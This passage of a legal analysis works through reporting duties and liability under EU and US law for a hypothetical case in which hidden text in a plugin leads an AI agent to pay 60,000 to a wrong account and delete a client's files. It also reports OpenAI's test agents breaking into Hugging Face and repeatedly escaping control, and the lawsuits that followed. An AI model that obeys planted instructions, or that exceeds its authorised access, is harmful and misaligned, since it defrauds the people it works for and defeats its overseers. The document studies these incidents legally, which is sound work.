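The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most likely to apply to the bookkeeping firm. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A breach includes the destruction of personal data as well as its exposure, so the private client's deleted files count along with the 400 clients' records.

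Only the controller's deadline is a fixed number of hours, so delays can add up when several companies handle the same data. If a hosting company takes three days to tell the harness developer, and the developer takes three days to tell the firm, the firm's 72 hours may start on day six. The firm could then first report the breach to the authority on day nine and still meet its deadline.

Each U.S. state has its own breach law. California's, for example, requires a business to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach of certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as names with Social Security numbers. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also send the attorney general a copy of the notice. The bookkeeping firm, with 400 clients, would fall below that number.

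Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors. A US company must file Form 8-K within four business days of when it decides that an incident is material, rather than when it discovers the incident, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule covers incidents on systems the company owns or uses, but not a flaw in software that customers run on their own computers. A listed harness developer therefore might not have to report under this rule even if thousands of its customers were compromised.

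### Who reports in the bookkeeping case?

The table applies if the failure happened in December 2026. H is commercial software that the firm installed, another company hosts M, and an individual gives P away. The firm is the controller of its clients' data, and none of the companies is listed on a stock exchange.

| Party | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H's developer | An attacker exploited a vulnerability in H (CRA) | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Yes, with the next row |
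| H's developer | Severe incident affecting H's security (CRA) | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Yes, with the row above |
| H's developer | Either of these events (CRA) | Affected users | No fixed number of hours | No |
| H's developer, if it also stores the firm's sessions | Breach of data it holds for the firm (GDPR) | The firm | Without undue delay | Partly, with the user warning |
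| The firm | Exposed records and destroyed files (GDPR) | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Partly, with H's reports |
| The firm | High risk to the people affected (GDPR) | The 400 clients and the private client | Without undue delay | No |
| The firm, if in California | Breach of listed kinds of data | Affected residents | 30 days | No |
| M's provider | **No clear duty**, unless this is a "serious incident" under the AI Act | European AI Office | 15 days under the code of practice | Possibly |
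| P's new owner | **No duty**; the CRA's would apply if the owner sold P | – | – | – |
| The bank | **No duty** under these laws, because its own systems worked normally | – | – | – |

Suppose the firm notices the wrong payment on Monday and tells H's developer. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the developer confirms that P's hidden text exploited a weakness in H and tells the firm that client records leaked as well. The developer's early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday and its fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Saturday. The firm's notice to the data protection authority is due about the same time on Saturday. If the developer publishes a clean template on the following Monday, its final report on the vulnerability is due two weeks later.

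H's developer could dispute the first row by arguing that P was malicious and H only passed along P's answer. The second row is harder to dispute because H failed to protect both confidential records and the payment function. ENISA's form classifies each notification as either a vulnerability or an incident, so the developer may have to file one of each for the same event.

None of these laws requires the firm to report the 60,000 payment. If P had caused only the payment, without exposing or destroying personal data, the firm could have stayed silent, and H's developer might never have learned that it had anything to report.

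In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single website for incident reports under several EU laws, including the GDPR and NIS 2, building on the CRA's platform. This would reduce the duplicate filing shown in the table but would not give M's provider or P's owner any new duty to report.

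## Who pays under United States law?

To recover the 60,000 dollars that went to the wrong account, the bookkeeping firm has to sue someone. In the United States, it would sue mostly under state law that courts developed before AI agents existed. *Tort* law lets an injured party sue over certain wrongs without relying on a contract. It differs from state to state, though courts often consult the Restatements, the American Law Institute's unofficial summaries of the law. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

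### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the firm must prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

The duty may be the easiest part to establish. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a chatbot, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the state's rule that anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, owes them a duty. H's developer fits this description because it chose the plugins in its template and the default rules for payments. M's provider could foresee prompt injections but had no control over the firm's payment rules.

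Whether H's developer broke its duty depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider how a company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored it and responded to incidents. It also expects the standard to rise as practice matures, so supervision that seems reasonable today may later count as careless. The Model Context Protocol's recommendation that a person always be able to refuse a tool call is not law, but it could serve as evidence of good practice.

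One classic test, from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the losses it would be expected to prevent. A party is careless if it omits a precaution when

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose 2,000 businesses use H's template, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing 60,000 to a bad plugin. The expected loss is 120,000 a year. If an approval screen for large payments would cost 20,000 to build and prevent most of that loss, leaving it out was careless. The difficulty is that nobody has reliable figures for $P$.

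H's developer would also argue that P's hidden text was a *superseding cause*, meaning a later, independent act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. A stranger's crime can be a superseding cause, but the argument is weak when the precaution should have guarded against that kind of crime. Attackers were already planting instructions in plugins before P's update.

The firm still has to prove what happened. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that proof is nearly impossible when several companies' agents work together and nobody records what passed between them. The bookkeeping case is easier because one harness called one plugin, but the firm needs P's answer from the session log.

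### Is software a product?

Under strict product liability, the firm would have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. The most recent Restatement on the subject defines a product as commercially distributed tangible property, and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way.

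Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In a case cited in *Garcia*, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game's ideas were not a product. Courts have disagreed about social media. A California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims over how several platforms functioned.

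In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, but not so far as they concerned the ideas it expressed. The court counted missing age checks and the chatbots' humanlike mannerisms as part of the design. It drew on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as a sign that courts are extending this approach from social media to AI.

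In the bookkeeping case, H lets an agent pay any sum without approval by default, which is plainly a matter of design. M's output is harder to classify, because a payment order consists of words but works as a command. M's provider could also argue that it sells access to a hosted service rather than a product. P may fall outside product liability if its owner gives it away, because the definition of a product requires commercial distribution.

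Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to judge whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was feasible. A safer design was feasible here, because H could have held large payments for approval. The firm could also claim that H's developer failed to warn it that P had changed hands. It would then have to show that a warning would have made a difference, and a firm that never read the template's release notes might struggle to do so.

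Even if the product is defective, the business may not recover the 60,000, because strict product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. It suits a claim over a death, as in *Garcia*, much better than a business's claim for lost money.

### The component-parts rule and *Garcia*

A company that supplies part of a product isn't automatically liable for everything the finished product does. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability makes the supplier liable in two situations:

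- the component was itself defective, and its defect caused the harm;
- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

*Garcia* is the best-known attempt to apply this rule to the company behind another company's AI product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Two former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies, which made the app. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

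Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither supplied a part of the app nor helped to integrate one. On 21 May 2025 the court let the claims go forward. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, that the founders built the app on Google's architecture, and that the app could not have existed without computing power from Google. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and the court held that these were enough for substantial participation. It also held that Google would not be a component supplier just because the app used technology similar to what Google had published.

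The court contrasted these allegations with an earlier case about a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That cooperation was not substantial participation, because most components are meant to work inside a finished product. A model provider that sells the same access to every customer seems closer to the seat maker than to Google as Garcia described it. A provider whose engineers adapt a model for one harness and help build that harness faces a greater risk of liability.

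Garcia also accused Google of *aiding and abetting*, meaning knowingly and substantially helping Character Technologies to do wrong. Neither carelessness nor providing routine services that anyone can buy is enough for this claim. The court let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had identified the dangers of the underlying model, and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies. M's provider knew that prompt injections happen, but if it had never heard of P, it lacked the knowledge this claim requires.

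A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, attributes the ruling that let the suit proceed partly to the judge's uncertainty about a new technology.

No jury decided whether Google had supplied a component. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Google and the founders as well as Character.AI, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and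 gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling in *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary decision, which gives later plaintiffs a detailed argument but which other courts need not follow.

In the bookkeeping case, P would be a defective component if it counts as a product. To hold M's provider liable, the firm would have to show that following P's text was a defect in M, although no model resists every such attack. Comparing M with other models could help, because a model that follows planted text far more often than its competitors is easier to call defective. Shaikh and Montaruli found very large differences between models in their tests of tool poisoning.

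H's developer is the assembler here because it put P into the template. Srinivasan points out that the rule assumes a fixed set of parts, whereas some agents choose their tools or other agents while they work. If H's agent had found P on a marketplace by itself, H's developer could have argued that it never chose P. But the developer did choose to let the agent select plugins, and that choice could itself be a design defect.

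### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for another, the *principal*, under the principal's control. An AI agent probably can't be an agent in this sense, because software isn't a legal person and can't agree to anything. Instead, Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to use three established ideas to consider whether the person or company that deployed the software authorised what it did.

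*Actual authority* comes from the principal's instructions, or from habits that imply permission. The bookkeeping firm authorised its agent to pay suppliers, so the agent had no actual authority to pay a thief. *Apparent authority* exists when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the principal authorised an act. The bank received a normal order with the firm's credentials, so it could argue that the firm had presented the agent as authorised to make the payment. Separate rules on electronic payments generally protect a bank that followed the security procedure it had agreed with its customer.

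A principal *ratifies* an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefit. Andrew Bird asked his agent to undo the cancellation that had moved him up the gym's waiting list. If he had knowingly accepted the better place instead, the gym could have argued that he had ratified the cancellation.

A supplier can also be its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sold screening software to employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case significant because it suggests an AI vendor may be directly liable along with the company using its product. But *Mobley* concerned employers who had handed part of their hiring to Workday, and the bookkeeping firm did not hand its payment decisions to M's provider in the same way.

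Srinivasan argues that the chain of authority breaks when one company's agent passes work to another's, because nobody authorised that combination. This is a problem for a firm that doesn't know which agents are working for it, but it matters less in the bookkeeping case, where the firm gave one agent its credentials and a task. An employer can be liable for acts within an employee's job even if it didn't approve each one, so if an employee clicked "approve" without reading, that would add to the firm's share of the fault.

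Agency law therefore helps an outsider hold the firm responsible for its agent, but it doesn't help the firm much in recovering money from its suppliers.

### The economic-loss rule and *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

The biggest obstacle for the firm may be the *economic-loss rule*, which often bars tort claims for purely financial harm. The usual justification is that businesses can divide financial risks by contract and should not be able to escape that bargain by suing in tort over a broken promise. Some states also apply the rule between companies that have no contract, partly because one mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people.

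Delta Air Lines' case against the security company CrowdStrike shows how the rule affects a claim over software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disabled customers' computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. It put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, according to 2LT International News.

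Delta sued three months later. CrowdStrike relied on the companies' 2022 contract, which limited its liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). Delta argued that applying the economic-loss rule would defeat what the parties had intended. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a Georgia state court rejected that argument, writing that the parties were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have agreed to avoid the rule (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*).

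Her order of 16 May 2025 nevertheless let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. Gross negligence is a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge held that this allegation was enough at that early stage, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised back door in Delta's computers.

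News reports disagree about which company the ruling favored. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says that Delta can pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today describes the judge as having dismantled most of it. The amount Delta could recover is at least as important as the number of surviving claims. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that the court would find Delta's case weak or limit its damages to a few million dollars. An award of $5 million would cover 1% of a $500 million loss.

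The bookkeeping firm's 60,000 is also a purely financial loss. If the firm bought H under a contract, a court that applies the rule strictly would limit it to claims under that contract. Its best hope would be an exception, available in many states, that allows a tort claim when the defendant broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as a statutory ban on breaking into computers. That exception would help the firm against an owner who planted P's hidden text, but probably not against H's developer, which was at most careless.

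Delta's argument about testing would also be harder to use against H's developer. CrowdStrike wrote its own update and decided when to release it. P's owner could change P without telling H's developer, so the developer might have had no chance to test the new version. The firm could still complain that H accepted P's updates automatically and that H's developer never reviewed P after the handover.

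The economic-loss rule does not normally bar claims for property damage, but courts disagree about whether electronic files are property that can be damaged. If they are, the private client could claim the 5,000 cost of restoring its files in tort. The client also has a contract with the bookkeeping firm, which may be a simpler basis for the claim. The other clients, whose records were exposed, may be unable to prove a financial loss if nobody has misused their data.

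### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" the plaintiff alleges (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

M's provider therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that M decided by itself to follow P's text, and H's developer and the firm cannot blame the payment on the agent acting by itself. If P is an ordinary program with no AI in it, the law may not cover P's owner, but the owner would also have no AI to blame.

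AB 316 keeps the other defences. A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. AB 316 creates no new right to compensation, so the firm must still prove negligence or another existing claim, and the economic-loss rule still applies.

AB 316 also does not determine which company in a chain is liable. Srinivasan criticizes the law for this, noting that three companies' systems may have interacted to cause one harm. H's developer may say that M should have resisted the hidden text, and M's provider may say that H should have held the payment. AB 316 allows both arguments because they blame another company rather than the AI's autonomy. Even without AB 316, courts might well have rejected the defense that the AI acted autonomously. In a Canadian case that Frankfurt Kurnit describes, an airline argued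 that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer.

### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 led to several legal actions, but none is a claim for damages by Hugging Face.

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including those that protect consumers and personal data. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of evidence and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They demanded that it stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that the tests would be controlled. They threatened action, but the letter was not itself a lawsuit.

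On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. LASST seeks an injunction and its legal fees, but no damages. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

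LASST uses AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it must still prove that someone at OpenAI "knowingly" caused the intrusion. It alleges that employees or officers had "actual knowledge" or were wilfully blind, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The statute requiring knowledge will rarely cover an agent's unexpected hacking if courts demand proof that a person knew about the particular break-in, but it could cover a great deal if knowing that such behaviour was likely is enough.

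California's Unfair Competition Law, under which LASST is suing, also requires it to show that it was itself injured. LASST says it diverted dozens of staff hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. OpenAI could reply that this is far removed from any harm the agents did. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting.

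In a separate case under the same computer-crime law, a federal court in March 2026 provisionally ordered restrictions on Comet, an AI shopping agent made by Perplexity. Comet had logged in to Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The court thought Amazon was likely to win, and the case went to an appeals court. If that reasoning survives the appeal, a user's consent will not protect an agent's maker when the website owner has refused access. The bookkeeping firm's agent did not enter the bank's systems against the bank's wishes, so this rule would not help the bank.

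California filed its own suit on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. He alleges that they misled the public about their safeguards and used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models they knew to be dangerous. He calls the Hugging Face intrusion "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it then obstructed his investigation.

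Bonta's two legal claims are that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and that its practices are a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of the public. He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found liable (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

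The penalties depend heavily on what counts as one violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, two defendants would owe a combined $400,000. If it counted a separate violation for each user who received a misleading assurance about safety, the total could be far larger.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its contacts with the attorney general's office. The sides also disagree on some facts. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's published timeline, a security alert led its staff to the agents.

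Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the intrusion, over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

The suits over the Hugging Face intrusion will probably do little to clarify how to divide responsibility between companies. OpenAI trained the models and ran the agents in its own tests, so the plaintiffs did not have to choose between suing a model provider and suing a deployer. Neither LASST nor California sued JFrog, whose software contained the flaws the agents exploited. Unlike these suits, the bookkeeping firm's case would raise the question of how to divide responsibility.

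### How a court would divide the 60,000

Suppose the firm overcomes the economic-loss rule and proves its claims. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to P's owner, 30% to H's developer, none to M's provider, and 20% to the firm for letting the agent pay unsupervised. Under *comparative fault*, the firm's award falls by its own 20% share, from 60,000 to 48,000.

If P's owner and H's developer can both pay, P's owner ends up paying 30,000 and H's developer 18,000. But P's owner has disappeared. Under joint and several liability, the firm can collect the whole 48,000 from H's developer, whose claim against P's owner for 30,000 is worthless. Under *several-only liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so H's developer pays 18,000 and the firm never recovers the other 30,000.

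Some states compromise by spreading a missing party's share over everyone else at fault. H's developer and the firm are at fault in the ratio 3 to 2, so the developer would bear another 18,000 of the loss and the firm another 12,000. A few states still apply the older rule of *contributory negligence*, under which a plaintiff who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing from a careless defendant.

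| Rule, if P's owner cannot be found | H's developer pays | The firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Missing share spread over the others | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Several-only liability | 18,000 | 42,000 |
| Contributory negligence | 0 | 60,000 |

The choice of state can therefore matter more than the jury's view of who was careless. California generally keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, while Florida has largely replaced it with several-only liability. If the economic-loss rule bars the claim, H's developer owes nothing in tort under any of these rules.

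Deliberate wrongs are an exception. Under the Restatement's rule on apportionment, a party that had a duty to guard against a particular intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. If P's owner planted the text and H's developer had a duty to protect the firm against that specific wrong, H's developer would owe 48,000, even in a several-only state that follows this rule. If an intruder planted the text, the same reasoning could apply to the intruder's share.

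Several-only liability also gives H's developer a reason to blame P's missing owner. The developer saves 6,000 for every 10 percentage points of fault that the jury moves from it to the owner. Under joint and several liability, the developer would save nothing, because it pays the owner's share anyway.

Joint and several liability can make a solvent company with a small share of the fault pay much more than that share. Suppose the jury instead assigns 45% to P's owner, 25% to H's developer, 20% to the firm and 10% to M's provider. Under several-only liability, M's provider pays 6,000. Under joint and several liability, the firm could collect all 48,000 from M's provider, which could then recover 15,000 from H's developer but probably nothing from P's owner. Model providers face the most risk from this rule because they are often the richest companies in the chain.

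The private client did nothing wrong, so their recovery is not reduced for fault. If the destroyed files count as property, then under joint and several liability and the original fault percentages, the client can collect the full 5,000 from the firm, which could then seek 1,500 from H's developer. Under several-only liability, the client could collect only 1,000 from the firm and 1,500 from H's developer, and would lose the remaining 2,500 unless the contract with the firm covered it. A lawsuit over 2,500 may cost more than it recovers, especially if it needs expert testimony about plugins.

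## Who pays under European Union law?

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but in the European Union the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts it as one. The directive makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defects, however careful they were. In the bookkeeping case, it could help the private client, whose personal files cost 5,000 euros to restore, but not the firm, which lost 60,000 euros.

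### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive it replaces covers products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction that closed this gap. Which rules apply depends on when the product reached the market, not when it caused harm. A harness first sold in 2025 stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it later, and a software update can count as a substantial modification.

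The directive binds governments, which must write its rules into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person normally can't rely on it directly against a company. As of about August, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's had not received a government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

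### Software as a product

According to its recitals, which explain the articles, the directive covers software whether it is stored on a device, accessed through a network or supplied as a service. Harness H, plugin P and the hosted model M can therefore all be products. The Cyber Resilience Act is narrower and leaves out most hosted software.

Information is not a product, and the recitals exclude the content of e-books and media files. P's owner might argue that the hidden text was only information. But P is a program that feeds its answers to other programs, and the client is complaining about what an agent did with those answers, not about something a person read and believed. Courts have not yet ruled on such arguments under the new rules.

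### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to learn, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

That last factor is especially relevant to a harness. H's developer could foresee that some plugins would return hostile text, so the client can argue that a harness is unsafe if it deletes files on such instructions without asking anyone. Under the recitals, a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

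It is harder to show that M is defective, because a court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect a model to resist every planted instruction. The client could point to a more resistant model, but M isn't defective merely because a better product exists.

A missing security update can also make a product defective. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates. But if a manufacturer could have supplied an update needed for safety and didn't, it can't escape liability by proving that the product was safe when sold. The recitals make an exception if the product's owner failed to install an available update. In the bookkeeping case the firm is the owner, so its failure to install an update could defeat this part of the client's claim, even though the client had no control over whether the firm installed it.

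### Which makers are liable

The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defects in the product and in any component integrated "within that manufacturer's control". The maker of a defective component is also liable. A component can be a *related service*, a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. M is a related service if H's developer supplies H with M already connected.

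A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates or supplies it, or consents to a third party doing so. In an example from the recitals, a television is presented as including a video application that the buyer must download from another company's website, and the television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the application. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it.

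H's developer is liable for P's defects because it put P in its template. If the firm had found P on a marketplace and connected it to H through MCP, the client would have to sue P's owner or show that H itself was defective. Harness developers therefore have a reason to supply harnesses without plugins and leave customers to add their own, even though customers are usually less able to check them.

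Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's product guidance treats a software change as substantial if it alters the product's intended function, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. The guidance was written with firmware updates and separate patches in mind, so it is poorly suited to an agent whose abilities change whenever a plugin changes.

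The bookkeeping firm used H's template as intended, so it probably modified nothing. Januschewsky, who develops software, also thinks merely using AI internally does not make a company a manufacturer. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. If the firm had rebuilt H into something its developer never foresaw, the client might have been able to sue the firm as a manufacturer.

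If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the client can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A developer in California that lets Europeans download its harness directly may have neither, and the client would then have to enforce a judgment abroad. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, the client can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month of the request becomes liable itself. The same rule applies to a marketplace only if it lets consumers buy from traders and gives them the impression that it supplies the plugin itself or controls the seller.

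### Evidence and presumptions

The client must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but has neither H's logs nor P's version history. The directive therefore requires the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once the client has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical records in an understandable form.

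This right applies only against a defendant. National law determines whether the client can get evidence from anyone else. A client who sues only H's developer might not get P's version history, so it can be worth suing P's owner even if the owner has no money.

If a defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. A company can't disclose logs it never kept, but according to the recitals, a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation is also presumed defective. The Cyber Resilience Act's design rules, which might provide such a requirement for H, don't apply until December 2027.

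The court must also presume a defect if the client shows that the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that erases someone's personal files while paying an invoice is arguably comparable.

If the client has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. In very complex cases, the client may need to show only that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. The client doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Reruns of the session, like those described earlier for the payment, would be strong evidence if the bad version of P led to the deletion and a clean version did not. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing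 that an employee deleted the files.

National versions of these rules already differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. A defendant who refuses in Finland would still risk the court presuming that the product was defective. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden set a lower threshold for easing the burden of proof than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the requirement that countries offer the same level of protection.

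### Defences, shared liability and recourse

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, unless the defect came from software still within the manufacturer's control. H's developer therefore can't escape liability by showing that P had no defect at launch if it consented to P's later updates. In the United States, by contrast, the developer might have a good defense to a negligence claim because it had no chance to test the bad update.

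A component maker has a further defence if the finished product's design caused the defect. M's provider could argue that H's design caused the defect because it let the agent erase files without approval.

Under the *development risk defence*, a manufacturer is not liable if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence probably wouldn't help M's provider, because prompt injection is well known, and the defence does not cover a discoverable defect just because nobody can eliminate it. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries whose laws or drafts keep the defence, while Finland's draft does not.

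If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the client can collect the whole 5,000 from any one of them. A third party's conduct does not reduce this amount. H's developer would owe the full sum even if an intruder had altered P or the firm had supervised its agent badly. A court may reduce the award only for the fault of the client or of someone for whom the client is responsible, which would not normally include the client's bookkeeper.

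The company that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law. Under the directive, however, it can't recover from a small company whose software component it built into its product if it agreed by contract to waive recourse. Small companies are generally those with fewer than 50 staff. Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left this rule out, and the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such waivers (Freeman and colleagues). No contract can limit what the client may claim under the directive.

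The client has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### Which losses the directive covers

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. According to Januschewsky, the directive removes the old rule that made the injured person bear the first 500 euros of property damage.

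The rule for data is stricter than the rule for other property. If an agent ruined a laptop that the client used for both personal and professional purposes, the directive would cover the laptop. It wouldn't cover a file used for both, because the recitals exclude data used even partly for professional purposes.

The recitals don't specify whose professional purposes count. H's developer could argue that the bookkeeping firm was using the client's files for its own work. This would be a strong argument for receipts the firm needed for a tax return, but a weak one for family photographs in the same shared folder. If restoring the photographs cost 4,000 and restoring the receipts cost 1,000, the client might recover only the 4,000. The worked claim below assumes that all the files were purely personal. If the client had a backup and could restore the files for free, there would probably be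 no loss to compensate.

The firm's loss of 60,000 does not qualify because it is purely financial, and it would not qualify even if the firm were a sole trader. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly notes that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable, even without fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. The 400 clients whose records leaked cannot claim under the directive for the leak itself and would have to seek compensation under the GDPR instead.

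### The client's 5,000 if P's owner sells the plugin

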